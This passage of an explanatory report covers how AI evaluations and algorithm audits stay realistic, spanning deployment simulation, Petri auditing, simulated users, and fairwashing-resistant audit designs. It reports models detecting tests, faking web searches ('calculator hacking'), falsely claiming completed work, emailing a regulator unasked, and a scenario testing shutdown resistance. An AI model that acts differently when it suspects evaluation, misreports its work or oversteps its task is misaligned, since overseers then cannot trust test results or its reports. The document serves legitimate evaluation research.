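The users in these tests were real people who wanted an answer, so the model had no invented persona to recognise. The last step also lets outsiders hold a developer accountable for its forecasts, if the developer publishes them.

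The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with file attachments, so its forecasts cover only part of real use.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with real conversations and conventional tests to find out whether a model could recognise it. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. It often relied on obvious cues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

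Unprompted remarks about being tested appeared in the model's written reasoning in 0.018% of real conversations but in 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional tests for scheming or cheating, roughly 70 to 1,500 times as often. In the simulation, every measure of evaluation awareness was within 2.6 times its rate in real use.

However, in this comparison GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had started itself. Before a real release, the new model has to continue an older model's conversations, and Li and colleagues found that judges are influenced by which model wrote a transcript. A new model might detect that the earlier replies differ in style from its own.

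### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest question for a developer is whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with one of OpenAI's standard tests, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For categories of forbidden content whose rate in real use had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the standard test did so in 7 (54%).

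The two methods differed on five of the 13 cases, and simulation was right each time. But three of the five concerned extremist content. The standard test had found no violations of that kind by any model, so it could not predict a change. Thirteen cases from three model changes are also too few to rely much on the exact percentages.

Predicting the rate itself was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results from real use, though they had improved the method after the model's release. On average, these forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation-based forecast was closer to the real rate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories. Developers most need a forecast when the rate changes substantially, and simulation was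 closer in 8 of the 11 categories where it had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. According to a retrospective check, the same method would have discovered this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. A simulation can evidently reveal a new kind of misbehaviour and still give a badly wrong estimate of how common it will be.

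Williams and colleagues traced the largest forecast errors by having GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. The model and conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the technical surroundings, such as the tools. Most of the largest errors came from these surroundings, and without those errors the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

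### Why tools are hard to imitate

A reply in a simple chat depends mainly on the conversation so far. A coding agent also reads files, runs programs and contacts other services, and a session can include hundreds of such steps. It may be impossible to recreate every file and service as it was during the original session. Running an unreleased model on the live systems instead could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

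OpenAI therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. The company tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. It gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

A judging model then saw a real and an imitated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. The imitation fooled the judge in 11.6% of pairs without the extra material and in 49.5% with all of it, which is about what guessing would produce. GPT-5.4 both imitated the tools and judged the results, so a stronger judge might still notice a difference. But when GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with imitated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions, which is better evidence that the method works.

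Few outside auditors could do the same because they lack the sessions and the code. For ordinary chat, they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on those replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

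That is a useful result for conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people were using much weaker models. An outsider would also usually have to grade the replies without seeing the model's full reasoning. The average error for deceptive and similar behaviour was 3.1 without the reasoning and 2.5 with it, though this difference could be due to chance. Tests built from public data can also be recognised, because an operator could check incoming requests against WildChat and treat any match as a test.

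### Making invented scenarios more convincing

Many tests still begin with an invented scenario, because testers want to examine situations that ordinary conversations may not contain. A common tool for this is Petri, the program that Souly and colleagues used for their sabotage tests. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, the AI model that runs the test is called the auditor.

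Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how convincing such tests are by giving a judging model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use (*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*). The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the test as more realistic. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell tests from real use.

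The simplest improvement is a realism filter. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a version in which a second model checks each of the auditor's moves before the tested model sees it, and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote the scenarios by hand, adding specific names and places and removing statements that nobody was watching. On Claude models, the two changes together cut stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. The filter alone cut it by 37% and the new scenarios alone by 22%.

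Kissane and colleagues instead gave the auditor real material, including the instructions and tool descriptions from actual coding assistants and the code of real projects. They tried this in 50 tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a bug without changing the accompanying checks, one of which was impossible to pass. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge, another copy of Sonnet 4.5, was much less likely to describe the test as "too clean".

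Real material helped less in chat, where the user's messages are most of what the model sees. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor examples of messages from people in unusual or vulnerable situations, but this helped little. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that a tool for writing lifelike messages improved the first message of a test but not the transcript as a whole.

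*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes critique refinement, a method that uses the tested model to improve the test. The auditor drafts its next move, and a copy of the tested model explains what would make the draft look more like real use. The auditor then revises the draft, and another copy of the tested model chooses between the two versions. In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts for every move, put each through two rounds of criticism, and used the winner of a knockout tournament between the four resulting versions.

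A second method, DISH, tests a coding model inside its real harness, which is the program, such as Claude Code, that normally supplies its instructions and tools. Petri's auditor usually invents an imitation of this program. With DISH, the model gets the same instructions and tool definitions as in normal use (Meridian Labs, *Dish*).

The table shows the realism win rates that Ahlqvist and colleagues measured using a copy of the tested model as the judge. They tried critique refinement on 149 varied scenarios and DISH on 24 coding scenarios, half of which were rewordings of the other half.

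| Tested model | Standard Petri, all scenarios | With critique refinement | Standard Petri, coding | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Critique refinement multiplied GPT-5.5's win rate by six, but GPT-5.5 still identified the test in 94% of pairings. DISH made a statistically significant difference only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In the coding scenarios, combining the two methods gave the highest win rate for every model, though GPT-5.5's was only 9%.

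These figures depend on the quality of the judge as well as the test. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, ranked the test as more realistic than real use in 66% of pairings before critique refinement and in 83% afterwards. A test can't be more realistic than real use, so a judge that scores it above 50% is probably relying on the wrong signs.

The odd scenarios explain part of the remaining gap. To remove them, Ahlqvist and colleagues started tests with the opening messages from 50 real coding sessions and compared each test with the original session. Neither method alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues had earlier found that most models did no better than chance on a similar comparison, and warned that more capable models would probably recognise their simulation more easily. The newer result is consistent with that warning, though the two studies used different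 simulations and sessions.

Ivanov and Africa published a method called LURE in 2026. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, it replays a real session in which a model used tools and adds a test request at the end, and the result is almost as realistic as a genuine conversation. Because the earlier part of the session is real, the auditor has to make only the last request convincing.

### What the extra realism costs

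Making a test more convincing may change what it tests. For GPT-5.5, critique refinement lowered a score for keeping to the scenario's purpose from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, a larger drop than for the other models. GPT-5.5's criticisms mentioned the purpose of the test only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8's, so its advice often led the auditor away from the behaviour being tested. When Opus 4.8 wrote the criticisms instead, tests of GPT-5.5 stayed closer to their purpose.

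The type of misconduct also changed. In ordinary Petri tests, the harm was usually explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the more realistic versions, someone with a plausible reason slipped a harmful request into routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with it. Opus 4.8 more often flattered users or claimed to have done things it had not. GPT-5.5's overall misconduct score fell. Many of its offences in the ordinary tests had been drastic acts that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic tests lacked the emergencies that had prompted them.

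This makes it hard to use such tests to measure how awareness affects behaviour. If a model behaves worse in a realistic test, it may no longer have suspected a test, or the auditor may have asked for something more tempting. Better behaviour is ambiguous too. Anthropic found that several models took less unprompted action in its more realistic tests, apparently because some of them failed to notice opportunities that now came later and among more mundane material. According to a summary by Ahlqvist and colleagues, Gram, a 2026 framework for testing Google's Gemini models, produced almost no sabotage once its designers had made the surroundings more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave. The earlier sabotage may have been an artefact of the test, but the designers made both changes together, so their effects can't be separated.

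Kissane and colleagues made tests more realistic while keeping the task the same, and found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. This is the cleanest of these comparisons, but it covers only one narrow kind of cheating. The judge still recognised about two-thirds of the improved tests as tests, so the experiment can't show how the model would behave if it were fully convinced that it was in real use.

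Auditors also have to decide whether to spend their money on realism or on more attempts. On a budget similar to that of critique refinement, Ahlqvist and colleagues let the ordinary auditor take 235 turns instead of 30, so it could try many approaches. The worst behaviour it found was more serious than the worst found with critique refinement, but the transcripts were less realistic. An auditor looking for any misconduct at all might prefer more attempts, while one who suspects that the model behaves well because it is being tested might prefer more realism.

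Another risk of critique refinement is that it gives the tested model influence over its own test. A model could recommend changes in order to make the test easier to pass. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this in the models' reasoning, but they did not study the risk.

### AI-played users compared with people

Deployment simulation stops after one reply, so nobody has to play the user. In a longer test, the user's replies usually come from another AI model that the tester has told to act as a customer or a student.

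*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI-played customers in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for AI agents. The same agent attempted the same 165 tasks, first with 451 people in place of the usual AI-played customer and then with 31 different AI models. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with AI models.

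The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. They tended to give all the necessary details at the start, and they seldom got angry when the agent made a mistake. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often. On an index of similarity to human users that runs from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

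The people in that study were also playing a role. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) makes this point about simulator research in general. Someone whose own flight has been cancelled might be less patient than a paid volunteer, which would make the real gap larger than the one measured.

An average can also hide errors in opposite directions. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty, so that an agent's success rate with simulated users averaged 50%. With American participants, the average was close, at 45%. But the agent's success rate with them was 31% on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and 39% on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Part of the first difference is a statistical artefact. The researchers picked the hardest tasks because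 the agent had failed all five simulated attempts, and some of those failures were probably bad luck.

The simulation was also less accurate for some groups of users than for others. The agent succeeded with 51% of speakers of Standard American English and 39% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error across difficulty levels was 12 percentage points for the first group and 20 for the second. An audit that relied on simulated users could therefore miss that a system serves one group worse than another.

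### Do purpose-trained simulators come closer?

Most simulators are assistants instructed to act like a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to predict what the person in a WildChat conversation would write next. An AI-text detector rated its messages 80% human on average, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's imitation of a user. In tests on coding and mathematics, GPT-4o scored 74.6% with a GPT-4o-based simulator as the user, but 57.4% with UserLM-8b.

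Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic, but they had no scores from people on the same tasks. A confused simulator would also lower an assistant's score. Zhou and colleagues included UserLM-8b and three other specially trained models in their comparison, and none closed the gap. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on their index, below most of the ordinary assistants they highlight, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The tested agent did worse with all four than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions.

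A newer model, UserLM-2.0, addresses that weakness. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) rewarded it during training both for conveying what the user was supposed to want and for fooling a detector. They retrained the detector every 25 steps so that the simulator could not rely on one trick. UserLM-2.0 covered at least 80% of the task, ended properly and passed for natural in 46.2% of its conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

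That is a large improvement, but more than half of the conversations still failed. The standard for naturalness was also lenient, because a conversation passed if it fooled any one of three detectors. By that standard, 71.8% of UserLM-2.0's conversations sounded natural, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, an ordinary assistant acting as a user. These results cover how the simulator writes and whether it completes its task, so they don't show that an assistant would score the same with the simulator as with people.

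A simulator can also sound like a real user but react differently to what the assistant says. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, looked at WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on a GPT-6 model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold.

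This matters for tests of sycophancy, which measure whether a model gives in when a user insists on something false. A simulated user that argues mainly when the assistant is wrong will rarely apply that kind of pressure. Showing the simulator examples of real users' replies did not help. Another GPT model and two Claude models responded to disagreement more like people do, but they pushed back far too often overall. Huang used AI models to label the replies, and no human checked the labels against the study's own definitions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

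These differences make the tests less representative of real use even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested, and they also give it evidence that it is. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest running the full set of tests with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks. If the ranking of the tested systems changes, the simulated results are not reliable.

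### Situations too rare to sample

The main objection to relying on real conversations is that the most dangerous situations seldom occur in them. If a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations, a simulation with one million has only about a 10% chance of including such a failure. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate. But this cannot reveal what a model would do with an ability that earlier models lacked if no past conversation calls for that ability.

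For those cases auditors have to invent a scenario, and adding real instructions and tools may not make it realistic enough. Kissane and colleagues tested a scenario in which a coding model learns that a newer version is about to replace it and has the means to prevent the shutdown. Even with real instructions and tools, the realism win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the story to be more plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real instructions and tools to the new story raised it only to 19.3%.

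A low rate may be unavoidable here and may matter less than it seems. When Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with one another, Sonnet 4.5 tended to rank those with harmful requests as the least realistic. It would therefore be fairer to compare an alarming scenario with equally alarming real conversations, where they exist, than to hold it to a target of 50%. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so the target also depends on the model.

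Some situations that outsiders have to invent are ordinary work inside an AI company. Souly and colleagues had to make up research tasks to test whether a model would sabotage safety work. OpenAI's employees presumably give its coding agents similar tasks every week, and the company has already shown that it can replay the agents' sessions. A developer could use such records to test for research sabotage in a setting the model has little reason to doubt. This method would not cover emergencies that have never happened, because there are no records of them to replay.

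## Can an audit be designed so that recognition does not matter?

Audits that record what real people see come closest to making recognition irrelevant, because they contain no invented users for a bot filter to catch. But auditors lose control over what each account does, and they reach few people from rare groups. Auditors can instead assume that the operator will recognise the audit, and try to design it so that false answers can be detected. Such designs work better for systems that make fixed decisions, such as approving loans, than for personalised feeds. Most of them also need some evidence that the operator doesn't control.

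### Real users instead of invented ones

Audits that buy ads already rely on real people to see the ads, and deployment simulation relies on real people's conversations. To study what a person sees in a feed, an auditor can ask for that person's records.

Zannettou and colleagues built a tool that lets TikTok users donate their data to researchers. A user requests a copy of their data in the app and, after a few days, receives a file that lists the videos they watched and liked, their searches, logins and private messages. The tool deletes the messages, profile details, IP addresses and purchases on the donor's device before anything reaches the researchers. The records go back to before the donor joined the study, so TikTok could not have chosen those earlier videos in response to the study.

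But TikTok writes the file and may leave things out. Mosnar and colleagues found that files for accounts used only on the website lacked most likes and follows. The files that Zannettou and colleagues collected listed a donor's comments but not the videos the comments were on.

A browser extension avoids this dependence by recording the page as the user sees it, including recommendations the user ignored. However, most people use social media through phone apps, which a browser extension can't observe. In AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022), the researcher Clément Henin adds that extensions worsen selection bias, because only people keen on auditing will install one. Paying a recruited panel can bring in other people but is expensive.

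Rare groups are a problem for all three methods. If one user in 500 sees a lot of self-harm videos, there is an even chance that a sample of 347 donors, the number Zannettou and colleagues recruited, includes no such user. An auditor with sock puppets could create twenty such accounts. An auditor also cannot change a donor's age and leave everything else the same.

### The Instacart price test

Auditors can regain some control by giving real people a script. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes a test of Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, which the group ran with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union. In September 2025, volunteers on video calls selected the same shop and put the same 18 to 20 items in their online baskets at the same time. They sent in screenshots of the prices and bought nothing.

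Instacart offered 74% of the items at more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost from $3.99 to $4.79. When an item's price varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. The totals for identical baskets varied by about 7%.

Using volunteers had drawbacks. The researchers could use submissions from only 193 of the 437 people who reported prices. Others had sent incomplete screenshots, chosen the wrong product or shop, or been unwilling to open an Instacart account. Most of the volunteers were members or followers of Consumer Reports, and the researchers acknowledge that the volunteers don't represent the American population.

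The researchers found no significant link between prices and a shopper's age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart. That fits with random price experiments, which Instacart advertised to retailers. But a study of 193 people spread over five tests could easily miss a modest difference between groups. Matched test accounts would be better suited to detecting one.

Instacart might have noticed dozens of accounts filling identical baskets within the hour. If it had, the obvious way to protect itself would have been to show everyone the same price, so recognition is a poor explanation for the price differences. If the volunteers had all seen one price, the result would have been much less convincing, because recognition could have explained it.

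The groups' estimate that the differences could cost a household about $1,200 a year is weaker, because it applies the 7% to all of a family's grocery spending, as if the family always got the most expensive basket. If Instacart assigned prices at random each time, much of the difference would even out. Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025, after the study had drawn attention to them.

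### Comparing the auditor's answers with everyone else's

When a regulator audits a company openly, the company knows which queries are tests. It may then make an unfair system look fair to the auditor, which is called fairwashing. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* identifies when an auditor can detect fairwashing.

Suppose hiring software accepts 50% of men and 12% of women. The women's rate is 24% of the men's, below the 80% threshold in US hiring guidelines. To reach 80%, the company must appear to accept 40% of women. It can do that by reporting about 32% of its rejections of women (28 of every 88) as acceptances.

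The company passes the audit if it falsifies 32% or more of its answers. If it falsifies fewer, it fails, and the auditor finds the unfairness even without discovering the lie. The blind spot therefore exists only at high rates of manipulation, and a theorem in the paper gives the rate at which it begins. In the paper's simulation, which also started from a ratio of 24%, it began at 32%. More queries to the same interface wouldn't help, because the company could falsify the same share of any number of answers.

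The auditor therefore needs a second source of data that the company doesn't control, such as the decisions that ordinary applicants received. If both sources use the same format, a single mismatch exposes the manipulation. But the formats often differ. For example, the interface for auditors may state each applicant's gender, while the public application form asks only for a name.

In the simulation, the auditor guessed gender from the last letters of French first names and was right 94.2% of the time. At that accuracy, about 7 of 127 comparisons would disagree even if the company were honest, so the auditor should accuse the company only if clearly more than 7 disagree. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons, it detected manipulation at the 32% rate 70% of the time. About 340 comparisons were enough to detect it every time, but that left fewer queries for measuring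 unfairness.

The auditor must use an independent source, such as a census, to find out how accurate the guesses are. If the company supplies that figure, it can exaggerate the expected error and pass off its false answers as part of that error.

The comparison also fails if the company controls both sources. An auditor who collects "ordinary" decisions with scripted accounts may be recognised there too, and get the same false answers from both sources. The paper suggests rotating IP addresses and imitating human behaviour, but then the audit again depends on scripted accounts passing as real ones. Records from real applicants avoid this problem. On a personalised feed, even those records are hard to use, because two users of an honest platform see different things.

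A comparison can also miss a company that changes very few answers if the auditor has too few check queries. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the true answers to those queries through crowdsourcing or from the company's public service.

If the company changes 2 of 400 answers, and the auditor can check 100 of them without the company being able to tell which, the chance of detection under the earlier formula is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. That formula allows the same query to be checked more than once. With 100 different queries, the chance is 44%. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to know the true answers to 311 of the 400 queries, and with that much independent evidence it would hardly need the company's answers.

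### Judging whether the answers are plausible

An auditor with none of the company's genuine decisions can still use the method from *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* and look for too many errors on labelled records, such as posts that any reasonable moderation system should leave up.

The records have to stay secret, because a company that knows them can always choose answers that look both fair and accurate. A public benchmark therefore offers no protection. The need for secrecy is a serious constraint for a regulator that has to explain its methods.

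The chance of detection depends on how unequal the records are. Let *τ* be the largest distance from the auditor's labels at which a company's answers still look honest. Let *δ* be the distance from those labels to the nearest set of answers that treats both groups equally. If the labels show no gap between the groups, *δ* is 0 and the auditor cannot detect the manipulation this method looks for. If *δ* equals *τ*, detection is certain, because any set of answers that looks fair is too inaccurate to look honest.

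A company can falsify its answers with the same techniques that engineers use to repair an unfair model, so a company that had really repaired its model might give identical answers. The method avoids this problem by assuming that an honest company's model always matches the records well enough. That assumption may not hold where making decisions more equal reduces accuracy, and the auditor could then accuse a company of falsifying its answers when it had made the changes the law was meant to bring about.

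### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

The oblivious audit that Godinot and colleagues propose lets the company know that an audit is under way, but not which of its answers count. It uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in a database without revealing which entry. The audit works as follows:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a long list of cases, such as loan applications.
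2. The company runs its model on every case and stores the answers. It also sends the auditor a digest, a short code computed from the answers, which lets the auditor check later that the company hasn't changed them.
3. The auditor picks a random sample of cases and sends an encrypted request for each.
4. The company combines the encrypted request with the whole database in one calculation and returns the result. Only the auditor can decrypt it, and it contains only the requested answer.
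5. The auditor calculates the gap between groups from the sample and compares any check queries with their known answers.

In an oblivious audit, the company doesn't know the sample, so it has to change answers across the whole list instead of just a few in the sample. For the model that predicts reoffending, Godinot and colleagues calculate that hiding half of the racial gap takes 39 changes in an ordinary audit and 156 in an oblivious one with a list twice as long as the sample. With 50 check queries, this raises the chance of catching the company from 68% to 90%. For the hate-speech model, the chance rises only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

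That comparison overstates the method's advantage. The theorem behind the figure of 156 gives a number of changes that would be enough to pass, not the smallest number that could work. Here, 156 changes would erase the entire gap on the list, while the 39 changes in the ordinary audit erase only half. By a standard approximation for random samples, a company could make about 94 changes and still pass four times out of five, the success rate assumed in the experiment. The chance of catching it would then be about 75%. Hiding the sample still helps, but much less than the published figures imply.

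The cryptography is fast. A lookup takes less than four seconds in an 8-gigabyte database and about a thousandth of a second in a 128-kilobyte one. The smaller database is more than large enough to hold yes-or-no answers for all 36,450 cases on the hate-speech list. But the auditor needs legal authority to make the company take part, and the company has to process many cases that nobody will read.

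The larger weakness is that the company recognises the entire list as a test, so *r* is 1 for every case. The company can run a fairer model on the list and keep the unfair one for its customers, and hiding the sample does not prevent this. Only the check queries could expose the substitution. Auditors also learn little about real customers if the list doesn't resemble them.

Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger version in which the company's model processes encrypted cases, so that the company never sees their contents. This requires far more computation and often changes to the model. If only auditors sent encrypted cases, the encryption would also reveal which cases came from auditors.

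### Proving which model gave the answer

Cryptography could also show that the audited model is the one customers use. The company would publish a commitment, a code that fixes the model without revealing it. With each answer, it would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the committed model produced that answer from that input and reveal nothing else. If the auditor's and customers' answers all came with valid proofs for the same commitment, the company could not use a different model for the auditor.

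Researchers have built parts of such a system. Godinot and colleagues describe work from 2023 on proving that a decision tree was trained fairly, work from 2024 that lets outsiders audit a model without seeing it or its data, and a 2025 method that certifies fairness on the data a model receives in real use. A related approach runs the model on secure hardware, but the auditor then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

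The proofs have to cover ordinary use. If the company proves only its answers to the auditor, it can run the committed model for the audit and a different one for everyone else. Someone therefore has to collect and check proofs from real customers.

Even then, the proof would show only that the same program ran for everyone. If that program takes a bot score as an input and treats suspected bots differently, the test users would still get different results from real users, even with the same commitment and valid proofs. To rule this out, the auditor would also have to know the model's inputs, including any data the company adds about the user.

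These methods need the company's active cooperation and can require a lot of computation. According to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources*, current regulation doesn't provide for zero-knowledge proofs, so an auditor can't count on a company to supply them.

### When some of the auditors are dishonest

Sharing an audit among several organisations makes it easier to cover different groups of users. A hospital, an employer and a charity may each have realistic cases that they can't show to anyone else. They can query the same model separately and exchange only counts, such as how many people in each group received a favourable decision.

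But an auditor who secretly works for the operator can invent its counts. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated this in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026). In the simulation, 20 honest auditors tested whether a language model labelled comments about Christians and Muslims as toxic at different rates. The true gap was 23 percentage points, but two dishonest auditors were enough to bring the shared estimate within the range that counted as fair.

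An honest auditor with unusual clients also produces unusual numbers, so discarding unusual reports would not solve this. Biswas and colleagues instead have each auditor send a fixed number of queries per round, and its new counts are compared with its earlier ones. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same set of cases, so its results stay fairly steady. A dishonest one has to keep changing its numbers to cancel out everyone else's, and the other auditors give reports that shift in this way less weight.

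With this defence, no very or moderately unfair model passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the limit were harder to judge, since a small error can change the verdict. The experiments assumed that the dishonest auditors didn't coordinate, which seems optimistic if one company is paying them all.

This design protects auditors from each other, but the operator could still recognize them. Biswas and colleagues assume that the operator can't tell the audit queries from normal traffic. The auditors in their system know each other's identities, so one dishonest auditor could give the operator the list of participants. The operator could then look for their accounts and answer them differently.

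### Access to data under European law

A regulator can avoid queries by requiring the operator to hand over its records. The European Union's Digital Services Act does this for platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use every month. The European Commission enforces these rules and can request information and open investigations (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as one of these search engines, so the law's data-access rules now cover a major chatbot.

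Researchers have two routes to platform data under Article 40 of the Act. The first covers data that anyone can see on the platform, and has applied since 2023. The second covers internal data, came fully into effect in October 2025, and requires researchers to apply through a national regulator for "vetted" status. The European Commission (2025) says that applicants must, among other things, be affiliated with a research institution, have adequate data security and promise to publish their results free of charge. Their research must also concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children.

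Access to internal data has been slow. A research team writes in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) that it waited about 80 working days for a decision on its request for TikTok data. Ireland's regulator, which handles TikTok because the company is based there, found that the application failed five of seven criteria. Regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By mid-September they had approved none, according to notes on a conference talk by Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

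Access to public data has depended heavily on the platform. Bruns writes that TikTok approves about three quarters of researchers' applications and X rejects about the same share. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, €40 million of it for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that X accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024 and had three part-time employees to assess them.

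Under the same decision, X's terms of service cannot forbid qualified researchers from scraping public data, and researchers don't have to ask first. But if X blocks their software, they have to contact the company and prove that they qualify before it lets their IP address through. The company then knows which address belongs to an audit. The ruling concerns public data, so it doesn't give researchers a right to run invented accounts.

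Internal records would cover real users in large numbers, including rare groups that no panel could recruit. They might also provide *r*, which test accounts alone leave unknown. A vetted researcher could learn it directly by asking what score a platform's bot filter had given the researcher's own sock puppets. No applications had been approved by mid-September, so nobody had yet obtained such data by this route.

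However, auditors can't simply trust the records they receive. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* reports that scientists in a Meta data-sharing programme discovered inconsistencies in the data the company gave them. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* reports that, during the 2024 European elections, researchers found that data from TikTok's official research interface didn't match its public site. Neither case proves intent to deceive, but a mistake can mislead an auditor just as badly.

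Even a small independent sample can test whether a large dataset is complete. Suppose the records a platform supplies omit 1% of the videos it showed. If browser extensions have captured 300 randomly chosen videos from people's feeds, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be missing from those records. The sample would be much less useful if the platform had removed only the most harmful videos and few volunteers had seen any of them.

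### The designs compared

The protections below work only under the conditions above. "Automatic filtering" means that software treats suspected bots differently without anyone intending to deceive an auditor.

| Design | Protection against automatic filtering | Protection against deliberate manipulation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data donation | Strong, because the donors are real users | Partial, because the operator writes the files | Little control, and few donors from rare groups |
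| Browser extensions and recruited panels | Strong | Strong, unless the operator can identify the participants | Recruitment, privacy and selection bias |
| Comparison with ordinary use | Strong if the second source is real users | Good for fixed decisions, poor for personalised feeds | A second source that the operator doesn't control |
| Private labelled records | Partial: reveals only filtering that causes many errors | Partial: some false answers pass as ordinary mistakes | Collecting the records and keeping them secret |
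| Oblivious audit | Little, because the company runs the list separately from ordinary use | Stops changes aimed at the sample, but not a substitute model | Legal authority, and answers to the whole list |
| Cryptographic proofs | None if a bot score is among the model's inputs | Strong if customers' answers are also proved | Computation and the operator's cooperation |
| Shared audit with consistency checks | None | Limits dishonest auditors, but not a dishonest operator | Coordination between organisations |
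| Access to internal data by law | Strong, because the records cover real users | Weak without an independent sample | Long applications, with none approved by mid-September 2026 |
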